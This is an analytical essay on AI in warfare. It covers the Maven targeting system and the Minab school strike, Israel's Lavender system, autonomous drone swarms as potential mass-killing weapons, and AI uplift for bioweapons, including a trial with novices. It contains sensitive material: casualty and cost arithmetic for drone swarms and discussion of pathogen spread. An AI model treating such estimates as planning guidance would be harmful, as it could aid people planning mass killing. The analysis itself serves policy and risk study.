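A guided weapon flies to the coordinates it receives, even if they are wrong. Armed forces produce those coordinates in several steps, and AI speeds up some far more than others. The best-known American system for this work, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to search drone footage. Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed the system, and more than 100,000 personnel now use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

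Target selection starts with collecting data. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. Focus's *Провал розвідки і технологій*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, puts the number of data sources at more than 150. No staff could watch them all, so software helps a great deal. Errors occur when the data are old or a correction is in another database.

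Next, the software proposes targets by picking out objects that look like tanks, launchers or headquarters. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time. That figure probably comes from tests that Bloomberg described in 2024, so it may be out of date. In those tests, human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time, and Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in snow. Maven also uses Anthropic's Claude, which, according to Military Times, ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

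Software can correctly detect a vehicle without establishing that the people in it are fighters, so a correct detection can still lead to a wrong strike. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, describes an American raid in Syria in 2019, during which Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The commander on the ground called in an attack on it that killed two men and blew an arm off a third. The survivor later told reporters that they were farm labourers driving home, a claim the US military rejected.

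When fighters are a small share of the population, even a good classifier produces a list with many civilians on it. Suppose a population of two million includes 30,000 fighters, and the software correctly flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians. The list then has 27,000 fighters and 19,700 civilians, so 42 percent of the people on it are civilians.

Human reviewers are supposed to catch such mistakes. In earlier wars, a staff could take several hours to draw up a proposed target list. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, has said that humans will always make the final decision, while AI cuts processes that took hours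 or days to seconds. Even if humans make the final decision, a reviewer who has only seconds can do little more than agree. Checking a thousand targets at two staff hours each would take 2,000 hours.

AI changes the fourth step, the strike itself, much less. Aircraft still have to fly and crews still have to load them.

| Campaign | Struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, first month, 2003 | about 19,900 aim points | 640 |
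| Gaza, first 35 days, 2023 | 15,000 targets | 430 |
| Iran, first month, 2026 | 11,000 to 13,000 targets | 340 to 430 |

The first row is the US Air Force's count, and the second is the Israeli army's. For Iran, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* gives the Trump administration's figure of 11,000 by the 32nd day, and O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 13,000 after one month. One target can include several aim points, so the Iraqi figure isn't directly comparable with the others. Still, American forces bombed at a very high rate in 2003 without modern AI.

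Targeting software saves labour. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that planning for about a thousand targets in the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now planned for twice as many in two weeks. That would make each planner well over a thousand times as productive. Sankar's company sells the software, and nobody independent has checked the figure.

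The last step is damage assessment, in which analysts find out what the strike hit and whom it killed. This is the easiest step to skip when many targets remain. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because a force that doesn't check can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

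### Gaza

Israel had been speeding up target selection for several years before the war in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli army chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that a machine it used in the 2021 war found 100 a day. The air force attacked about half of them.

The most detailed account of the AI targeting systems Israel used after October 2023 comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine*'s *'Lavender'* (2024). One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to bomb. Another, Lavender, gives people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct, and then let its staff rely on the list.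 One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man.

Although the men on the list were selected individually, these officers said the army found it easiest to bomb them at home, where their families were. It accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant in the first weeks, and more than 100 to kill some senior commanders. For junior militants, it often used unguided bombs to save the expensive guided ones, and it skipped the damage assessment afterwards.

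The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Abraham's six sources were anonymous, though all had served in the war. The army has not released data that would let outsiders test the 90 percent figure. If that figure is correct, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake.

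Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 dead by the ceasefire of October 2025. Its count doesn't separate fighters from civilians, and nobody has established how many died in strikes on targets that software had flagged.

### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes over the following months, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit one of the first day's targets, an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children.

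The missiles worked as intended, but the main targeting database had wrongly listed the school as a military site for years. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guards, an Iranian military force. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and an image from 2018 showed a football pitch and painted playground markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*.

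The military had several later chances to catch the error. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Some of Cooper's staff relied on Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but it didn't. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian harm prevention teams by about 90 percent, leaving Cooper's command with one specialist out of ten, and no one on the team reviewed the school.

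People who know the process disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that the base would have been on a target list people had compiled over decades, and that AI might have prevented the strike, since even an internet search turned up the school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed. These accounts are compatible, because humans made the original error and their confidence in the software gave them a reason not to check again. No published evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself.

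Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that re-check old intelligence. The Pentagon has said only that it is still investigating. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike and another the same day in Lamerd, which killed 22 people, were war crimes. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council and said that only Iran had committed war crimes.

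Supporters of AI targeting expect it to reduce civilian deaths by making strikes more accurate. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had done so, and reports in a companion piece, *Maven's dawn* (2026), that civilian harm in Somalia rose after American forces began using it. The timing alone doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, but faster targeting can do more harm even if the error rate stays the same. If one target in a hundred is wrong, a force that strikes ten targets a day hits a wrong one about every ten days, while a force that strikes a thousand a day hits about ten wrong ones daily.

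### Killing leaders, breaking systems

Accuracy should be most able to replace explosive power against a country's leaders, since a government has far fewer of them than soldiers. The main difficulty used to be finding them. Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003) examined 50 American strikes on Iraqi leaders during the 2003 invasion and found that none had killed its intended target, although they killed dozens of civilians. The bombs were accurate to about 10 metres, but the attackers often located people by their satellite phones, which gave positions only to within about 100 metres. With a lethal radius of 25 metres and a CEP of 100 metres, the formula gives a 4 percent chance of killing the target.

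By 2026 the attackers had become much better at killing leaders. The opening strikes on Iran killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Irish Times' *Khamenei is gone but Iran’s system is built to endure* (2026) reports that an attack on a meeting in Tehran killed 30 key officials, including the defence minister, the chief of staff of the armed forces and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards. Few nuclear strikes on Tehran could have removed more of the government's top leadership, and a nuclear strike would also have killed much of the city's population.

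The government survived, and within little more than a week the clerical assembly that chooses the supreme leader had appointed Khamenei's son Mojtaba (O'Neill, *The war in Iran*, 2026). Iran also quickly replaced other leaders killed in later strikes, according to Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). In June the two sides announced a deal to stop the fighting, but it didn't last. In early December Iran was still keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed to most oil tankers and calling its conditions for reopening it non-negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

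Studies disagree on whether removing leaders weakens militant groups. Jenna Jordan's *When Heads Roll* (2009) examined 298 cases in which governments had killed or captured leaders. Large, old and religious groups usually survived, and groups that lost a leader were less likely to collapse than groups that didn't. But governments may target the leaders of the most resilient groups, which would have survived anyway. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) tried to avoid this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders, since luck often determined which attempts succeeded. It found that successful attempts made the insurgents' defeat more likely and their attacks less frequent.

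Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken applied a similar method to heads of state in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). Countries whose autocrats were assassinated were 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than countries whose autocrats survived an attempt. However, most of these attempts were not foreign air strikes, and a population under bombardment may react differently.

Recent attacks on leaders have been followed by concessions but not full surrender. Israel killed most of the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in September 2024, and also invaded southern Lebanon. Two months later Hezbollah accepted a ceasefire without the truce in Gaza that it had demanded, but by March 2026 it was at war with Israel again. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, his party stayed in power, but his vice-president took over and began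 cooperating with Washington on oil.

Killing leaders can also make a war harder to end, because someone has to order a surrender and be obeyed. In August 1945 Japan's armies surrendered because the emperor, whom the Americans had not killed, ordered them to.

An attacker can make up for limited explosive power by aiming at a few vital installations. In 1943 American bombers attacked Germany's ball-bearing factories because they expected nearly every machine to need ball bearings, but Germany drew on its stocks, moved production and bought more abroad. The attacks on its synthetic-fuel plants in 1944 worked much better. They cut the production of aviation fuel by more than 90 percent in five months and grounded much of the air force, because Germany had no substitute and the bombers kept coming back. Germany still fought on until foreign armies overran it. Better target selection might help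 an attacker pick targets like the fuel plants first, but destroying them would not necessarily make a country surrender.

### Long lists

By July 2026, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets in Iran. A commander in that position can stop, bomb the same places again, or widen the definition of a target. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army widened its definition in Gaza. Before the war, it deliberately killed men at home with their families only if they were senior commanders. Once the war began, it extended the practice to junior militants, who were too numerous to list by hand.

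Attacks on selected people can kill very large numbers. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people, picking them by name or to fill quotas. The police already controlled the country, but as Schelling pointed out, missiles can reach people whose army is still undefeated. Nobody has reported strikes on all 37,000 people on Lavender's list, but if an air force struck each of them at home and each strike killed three others, 148,000 people would die, slightly more than the higher estimate of deaths at Hiroshima.

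For now, the supply of weapons limits such a campaign more than the number of identified targets does. At 500 targets a day, the top of the range that American forces sustained in Iran, striking a million people one by one would take five and a half years. Using Tomahawks, at roughly two million dollars each, would cost about two trillion dollars. A nuclear arsenal could kill as many people in an afternoon. To approach that speed, an attacker would need far more weapons, and far cheaper ones, such as small drones that select individual people as targets.

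## Autonomous drones as a means of mass killing

Russia and Ukraine build millions of small armed drones and use them to kill individual soldiers. A pilot steers nearly every one of these drones by camera, so the number of pilots limits how many people an army can hunt at once. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, expects that limit to disappear once drones can find and attack people without supervision.

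### Killing by the number bought

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell argued that killing becomes scalable if a weapon needs no human to supervise each attack. (The institute campaigns against autonomous weapons and made *Slaughterbots* with him.) In computing, a service is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. Google, for example, answers billions of queries a day by adding computers, without hiring people to answer them. The number of people killed by autonomous weapons would likewise depend on how many weapons the attacker can buy. Russell's example is the Kargu, a Turkish drone about the size of a football, whose maker advertised face recognition and autonomous attack. He warned that someone who bought a couple of hundred thousand of them could wipe out a city or an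 entire ethnic group.

The attacker could also choose its victims. *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (Weber, 2023) describes a fictional executive in the film *Slaughterbots* who promises to kill only the bad half of a city and declares nuclear weapons obsolete. The drones in the film use social media profiles to pick out politically active students. Russell considers it an advantage for the attacker that the buildings would survive, because a working city is more useful to a conqueror than a radioactive crater. He thinks a swarm could control a city the size of New York by killing a few selected people and staying as a threat to everyone else.

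Small drones would have difficulty staying over an area because they run on batteries and typically fly for well under an hour. The attacker would have to keep replacing them from bases that the defenders could attack.

In 2021 Russell said that he and three good graduate students could build, in six to eight weeks, a single drone able to find a particular person inside the UN building. He thought a government project like the Manhattan Project would produce a swarm capable of mass killing in less than two years. More than five years later, nobody has publicly shown such a swarm. That doesn't refute him, since no government is known to have run such a project. But Russell was puzzled that the publicly known technology wasn't further along.

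He also doubts that governments could keep these weapons to themselves. About 75 million Kalashnikov rifles are in private hands, and arms companies already sell autonomous weapons, whereas no company sells chemical or biological ones.

### Should the law treat them like nerve gas?

Zachary Kallenborn wants governments to classify some drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. The drones in a swarm share information and adjust their behaviour to one another. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), he applies the label only to swarms that are armed and that move and choose targets by themselves. If humans choose the targets, he sees no moral difference between a swarm and any other long-range weapon.

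Kallenborn bases his case partly on numbers, arguing that a swarm can grow until it passes any casualty threshold and that 10,000 drones with large bombs would pass nearly all of them. As evidence that scaling is easy, his article for the Modern War Institute cites the chip company Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. This is weak evidence, because nobody was trying to shoot those drones down and drones in light shows usually follow preset paths. His own study notes that those at the 2018 Winter Olympics did not communicate with each other.

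Kallenborn also argues that such a swarm cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Its software would have to distinguish a rifle from a rake, in rain and shadow, and a soldier from a farmer carrying a rifle. A wounded soldier may be off limits unless he is still fighting. If one drone marks a civilian as a soldier and shares this with 10,000 others, they all make the same mistake. Mobility adds to the danger. Kallenborn gives the example of an automatic gun turret on the Antarctic sea ice, which threatens almost nobody while it stays in place but could reach a research station if it had wheels.

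He concedes that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction and that they kill with ordinary bullets and explosives. He expects them to be poor deterrents, because a threat has to be reliable and defenders have many ways to stop drones. An inventory he cites listed 537 counter-drone products. On the podcast, he said that a million drones might do as much harm as the Hiroshima or Nagasaki bomb, but that he couldn't imagine a swarm matching the largest Soviet bomb. He did not really dispute critics' point that swarms don't reach the scale of nuclear weapons.

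Other critics would drop the term "weapon of mass destruction" because it lumps together weapons that work differently and need different countermeasures, and because politicians can use it to build support for a war. Kallenborn replies that alternatives such as "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" also lump different weapons together.

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, disputed the film's premises. He argued that the film assumes governments will mass-produce small drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works, and that terrorists can obtain the drones and coordinate a huge attack. Russell and three colleagues published a rebuttal. Since then, governments have mass-produced small lethal drones, though for use against soldiers, and several defences have worked fairly well.

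The legal case for calling drone swarms weapons of mass destruction also has gaps. In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Viveros Álvarez argues that nobody could meaningfully control thousands of drones, so a large swarm would be inherently indiscriminate and therefore already prohibited by the laws of war. But she bases her criteria for a weapon of mass destruction on dissenting opinions by judges of the International Court of Justice, which are not binding. One of those judges objected to nuclear weapons because a single use could "kill millions", and no swarm that anyone could field today could do that. It is also hard to call a weapon inherently indiscriminate if it can be used acceptably in some places. Kallenborn himself accepts that a swarm attacking warships on the open ocean could much more easily distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

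### Two meanings of "discriminate"

Russell and Kallenborn both want to restrict autonomous drones, but their reasons seem to contradict each other. Russell fears drones that discriminate between targets well enough to kill one ethnic group and spare its neighbours, while Kallenborn wants to class drones with nerve gas because they can't discriminate.

Much of the contradiction comes from using "discriminate" in two senses. The laws of war require an attacker to judge whether somebody is a fighter, which depends on context. Someone who kills by profile only needs to know whether a person has a certain face, skin colour or style of dress, which a camera can recognise far more easily. Kallenborn warns that swarms might appeal to genocidal governments because ethnic markers are often visible.

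A dictator might also accept an error rate that a law-abiding army's lawyers ought to reject. If drones scanned each of a million people in a city once to find 1,000 activists, and the software wrongly matched one face in a thousand, the drones would kill about 1,000 bystanders along with the activists.

Better software would weaken Kallenborn's argument but increase Russell's concern. Kallenborn accepts that future drones may learn to tell soldiers from civilians. A swarm that could do so would no longer meet his definition of a weapon of mass destruction, though it could still kill just as many people. Russell agrees that better recognition could reduce accidental deaths, but the same software would help someone who wanted to kill civilians. Russell's argument is therefore the stronger one for measuring destructive capacity, because it doesn't depend on drones misidentifying people.

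Drones' better aim could also make chemical weapons more attractive. Kallenborn points out that armies gave them up partly because the wind could blow the poison onto their own troops or civilians, and drones might reduce that risk.

### A million drones against one warhead

How many people a swarm could kill depends on the number launched and on what happens to each drone along the way:

deaths = N × a × f × k

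Here N is the number of drones launched, a is the share that arrive, f is the share of those that find a person, and k is the share of those that kill the person they find. If half arrive, half of those find a person and 40 percent of those kill, one drone in ten succeeds, so killing 100,000 people takes a million drones. At that rate, Russell's roughly 200,000 Kargus would kill about 20,000 people, a small fraction of a large city's population.

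Nuclear warheads can kill as many people as drones for far less money. Ukrainian attack drones cost about $500 each, so a million would cost $500 million. Drones that can find people by themselves need better computers. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 AI guidance kits for Ukrainian drones for about $50 million, or $1,500 each. Adding a kit to each of the million drones would raise the total to $2 billion, or between $5,000 and $20,000 per death. The latest American nuclear bombs, which reuse parts of older ones, cost more than $20 million each, or a little over $200 per death if one killed 100,000 people.

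A million drones weighing 2.5 kilograms each, including explosives, would weigh about 2,500 tonnes in total. An American submarine warhead with a yield of about 100 kilotons weighs about 100 kilograms. If one person took a minute to launch each drone, launching a million would take 16,700 hours of work, and launching them all within an hour would take 16,700 people. A small crew can launch a ballistic missile, which can deliver several warheads within about half an hour.

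Those figures are for one warhead. In the wars that Xia and colleagues modelled, a 100-kiloton warhead directly kills about 82,000 to 500,000 people on average, so a million drones would kill as many people as 0.2 to 1.25 warheads. Matching the 360 million direct deaths in their largest war would take 3.6 billion drones, which would cost $1.8 trillion for the cheapest kind.

Nuclear weapons require a much larger initial investment, though. A state has to spend billions of dollars on reactors or enrichment plants before it has its first warhead, while $50,000 can buy a hundred drones. Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle of Mosul. On the assumptions above, a group with a thousand autonomous drones might kill about a hundred people. Such a group couldn't get a nuclear arsenal, so the cost advantages of having one would be irrelevant to it.

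The shares in the estimate are guesses, so it is worth changing them.

| Case | Arrive | Find a person | Kill | Deaths per million drones | Drones needed for 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 50% | 50% | 40% | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Surprise attack on crowds | 80% | 90% | 50% | 360,000 | 280,000 |
| Strong defences | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20,000 | 5 million |
| People indoors | 50% | 5% | 40% | 10,000 | 10 million |
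| Strong defences and people indoors | 10% | 5% | 40% | 2,000 | 50 million |

Because the formula multiplies the shares, halving any one of them halves the deaths, but some can change more than others. Perfectly lethal drones would multiply the starting estimate by only two and a half, while strong defences could cut it by a factor of five and closed doors by a factor of ten. The share of drones that find a person would also fall during the attack as people ran indoors, so speed would be very important to the attacker, but a million drones are hard to launch quickly.

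The estimate is also too high when few people are within reach. If 100,000 people are outside and 100,000 lethal hits fall on them at random, some victims are hit more than once and only about 63,000 die. In general, the number of deaths is about M × (1 − e^(−H/M)), where M is the number of people exposed and H is the number of lethal hits. Drones that shared information could avoid some of the repeat hits, but deaths still couldn't exceed M.

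### The test in Ukraine

Supply no longer limits the use of drones for mass killing. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million small piloted attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025, or more than a million every three months. Vladimir Putin said that Russia built more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024.

Estimates of how many attack drones succeed vary with the source and the definition of success. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), found that between 60 and 80 percent of Ukrainian attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 percent of his team's flights hit the intended target. The rate fell to between 20 and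 30 percent when he included missions the team had to call off because of weather, faults or jamming. The starting assumption above, that 25 percent of the drones find a person, falls within that lower range, although his team usually knew where the target was before takeoff.

Ukraine's government claims about 820,000 filmed drone strikes for 2025, including nearly 240,000 that killed or seriously wounded soldiers. If Ukraine used the 4.5 million drones it planned to buy, about one in 19 killed or seriously wounded someone. The estimate is rough because the claims come from one side, some drones make several flights, and many drones target vehicles rather than people. Still, an attacker who expects one death for every ten drones seems optimistic, at least against soldiers who are prepared for an attack.

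A fully autonomous drone might avoid the causes of most drone failures in Ukraine. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, which a fully autonomous drone would not need. Both armies already use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable as a partial solution. Another is software that keeps the drone on a target after the pilot has chosen it. Kateryna Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that such guidance can raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Much of her evidence came from developers and soldiers, and the higher success rate may fall as new countermeasures appear.

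In that arrangement a human still picks the victim, so Russell's argument doesn't yet apply. A UN report suggested that an autonomous drone had attacked people in Libya in 2020, but according to Weber nobody confirmed it. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones were attacking without human oversight. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used swarming software in more than a hundred operations, usually with three drones at a time. Activists said in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflict zones, but not widely (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Going from three drones to a million is a very large step, even if the software for each drone is nearly ready.

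Ukraine has had considerable success stopping the larger drones that Russia launches at its cities. On the night of 6–7 September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones, some of them decoys, and 13 missiles. Ukraine's air force said it shot down or jammed 747 of the drones. The attack killed at least four people. These drones mostly fly at buildings rather than search for people, so the low death toll is only partly due to the defences.

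Shooting down a million small drones would be much harder. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, several times as much as a $500 attack drone, and the defender would need them wherever the attack came. Nets, walls and early warning are more cost-effective because their cost doesn't rise with every drone the attacker adds.

The closest thing so far to the attack in *Slaughterbots* has happened around Kherson, a Ukrainian city just across the Dnipro river from Russian positions. Russian pilots there have chased pedestrians, cyclists, cars and ambulances with small drones. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry called the attacks crimes against humanity and reported that they had killed almost 150 civilians since the previous July. Residents avoid going out when they can, and the authorities have hung nets over streets and roads. The number of Russian pilots and the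 shortage of people outdoors both limited the death toll, and autonomy would remove only the limit set by the number of pilots.

A surprise attack deep inside an unprepared country could go much better for the attacker. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia on trucks and used them against nuclear bombers at their bases. But 2,500 tonnes of drones would be much harder to hide. If an attacker instead used a million drones at about 12,000 a day, the average rate of Ukraine's planned purchases, the campaign would last some 80 days. By Schelling's test of speed, it would resemble the slow killing of earlier wars, and the victims would have time to hide, adapt and fight back.

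### Two more years of talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. The treaty's members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November. Government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

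Brazil and six other countries had proposed opening negotiations on binding limits. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The Los Angeles Times reports that campaigners blamed Russia and the United States. More than 100 states favoured a new treaty, and Ukraine was among those that supported or would have accepted one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly. No country has a veto there, but the resolutions aren't binding.

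The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others. Its proposal would address both Kallenborn's and Russell's concerns without settling whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction. Russell has suggested a narrower ban in case the major powers refuse a full one. It would allow autonomous tanks and submarines and prohibit only small weapons designed to kill people. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 is a precedent, since it banned exploding projectiles of less than 400 grams.

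Compliance with either rule would be difficult to verify. As Kallenborn notes, autonomy exists mainly in a weapon's code, so inspectors could count the drones in a warehouse without learning whether they need pilots. A country with millions of piloted drones might be able to make some autonomous by changing the software, although cheaper models would also need new hardware.

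## Biological weapons made with AI assistance

A contagious pathogen comes closer than any other existing weapon to a nuclear arsenal in the number of people it could kill. It multiplies inside the people it infects, who can then pass it on, so the number of deaths depends very little on how much of it the attacker made. An attacker using a drone swarm, by contrast, has to buy every drone. Few people have the skills to make a contagious biological weapon, and biosecurity researchers worry that AI could give those skills to many more.

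### Weapons that multiply

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R₀ is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and after 30 rounds of infection to more than a billion. An outbreak that started with a thousand cases would reach a billion only ten rounds sooner.

Growth slows as fewer people remain to infect. In the simplest model, the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, satisfies

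z = 1 − e^(−R₀ × z)

This is the formula for drones that hit people at random, except that each infected person adds new infections. It predicts that 58 percent of the population will be infected for an R₀ of 1.5, 80 percent for 2 and 94 percent for 3. The formula doesn't include the quantity released. If R₀ is below 1, the outbreak dies out. The model assumes that people behave as usual, which they rarely do in an epidemic, so real outbreaks usually infect fewer people.

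Some of the agents that states stockpiled during the Cold War don't spread from person to person. The harm they do depends on the amount released, as with a chemical weapon, so they don't rival a nuclear arsenal in the way that contagious agents do.

Estimates of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic range from 17 million to 100 million. The most common figure is 50 million, or nearly 3 percent of the world's population at the time. The same share today would be about 230 million people, well over half of the direct deaths in the largest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled. For the much milder COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 percent of the world's population.

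Diseases have sometimes killed a far larger share of a population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, when nobody had antibiotics. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* puts the number of Aztecs killed by smallpox in 1519 and 1520 at five to eight million. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to illustrate a monopoly on superintelligence, but that conquest owed a great deal to a disease the conquistadors had brought by accident.

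No deliberate attack has caused a pandemic. The deadliest known biological attacks were probably those of the Japanese army in China during the Second World War. Estimates of the deaths from those attacks range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

### Materials and expertise

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes heavy industry. More than 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending through 1945 went to the two sites that made these materials, while about 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. A finished design from an AI would therefore have saved the project very little money.

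Biological weapons don't need the kind of industry that nuclear weapons do. Hospitals, universities and drug companies use much of the same equipment for ordinary work, which makes it hard to control. The main obstacle is acquiring the expertise, which AI might be able to provide. In an essay quoted by Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that many people may want to kill millions but lack the ability, and that a powerful AI could give it to them.

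But expertise in biological weapons involves more than information. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that teams develop much of the necessary skill by working together for years, and that secrecy makes it harder to pass on.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money. It attempted several biological attacks in the early 1990s, and none is known to have killed anyone. In one, it released a strain that was harmless to people. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed former members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), concluded that chemical weapons seem easier for such groups to make than biological ones.

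An AI model might have caught the cult's mistake with the harmless strain, but it would have been less help with problems that nobody in the laboratory noticed or thought to describe. The agents Aum is known to have released were not contagious, so even a competent attack would not have started a pandemic.

### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A written test doesn't show whether a beginner with the same model could carry out the laboratory work.

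In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

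Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

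The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result.

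The participants had an easier job than a real attacker in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. However, the models they used are now more than a year old and were often wrong. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

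Why the novices failed affects how far the result applies to newer models. If they failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better chatbots would not help them much. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice had also caused many failures. According to their analysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

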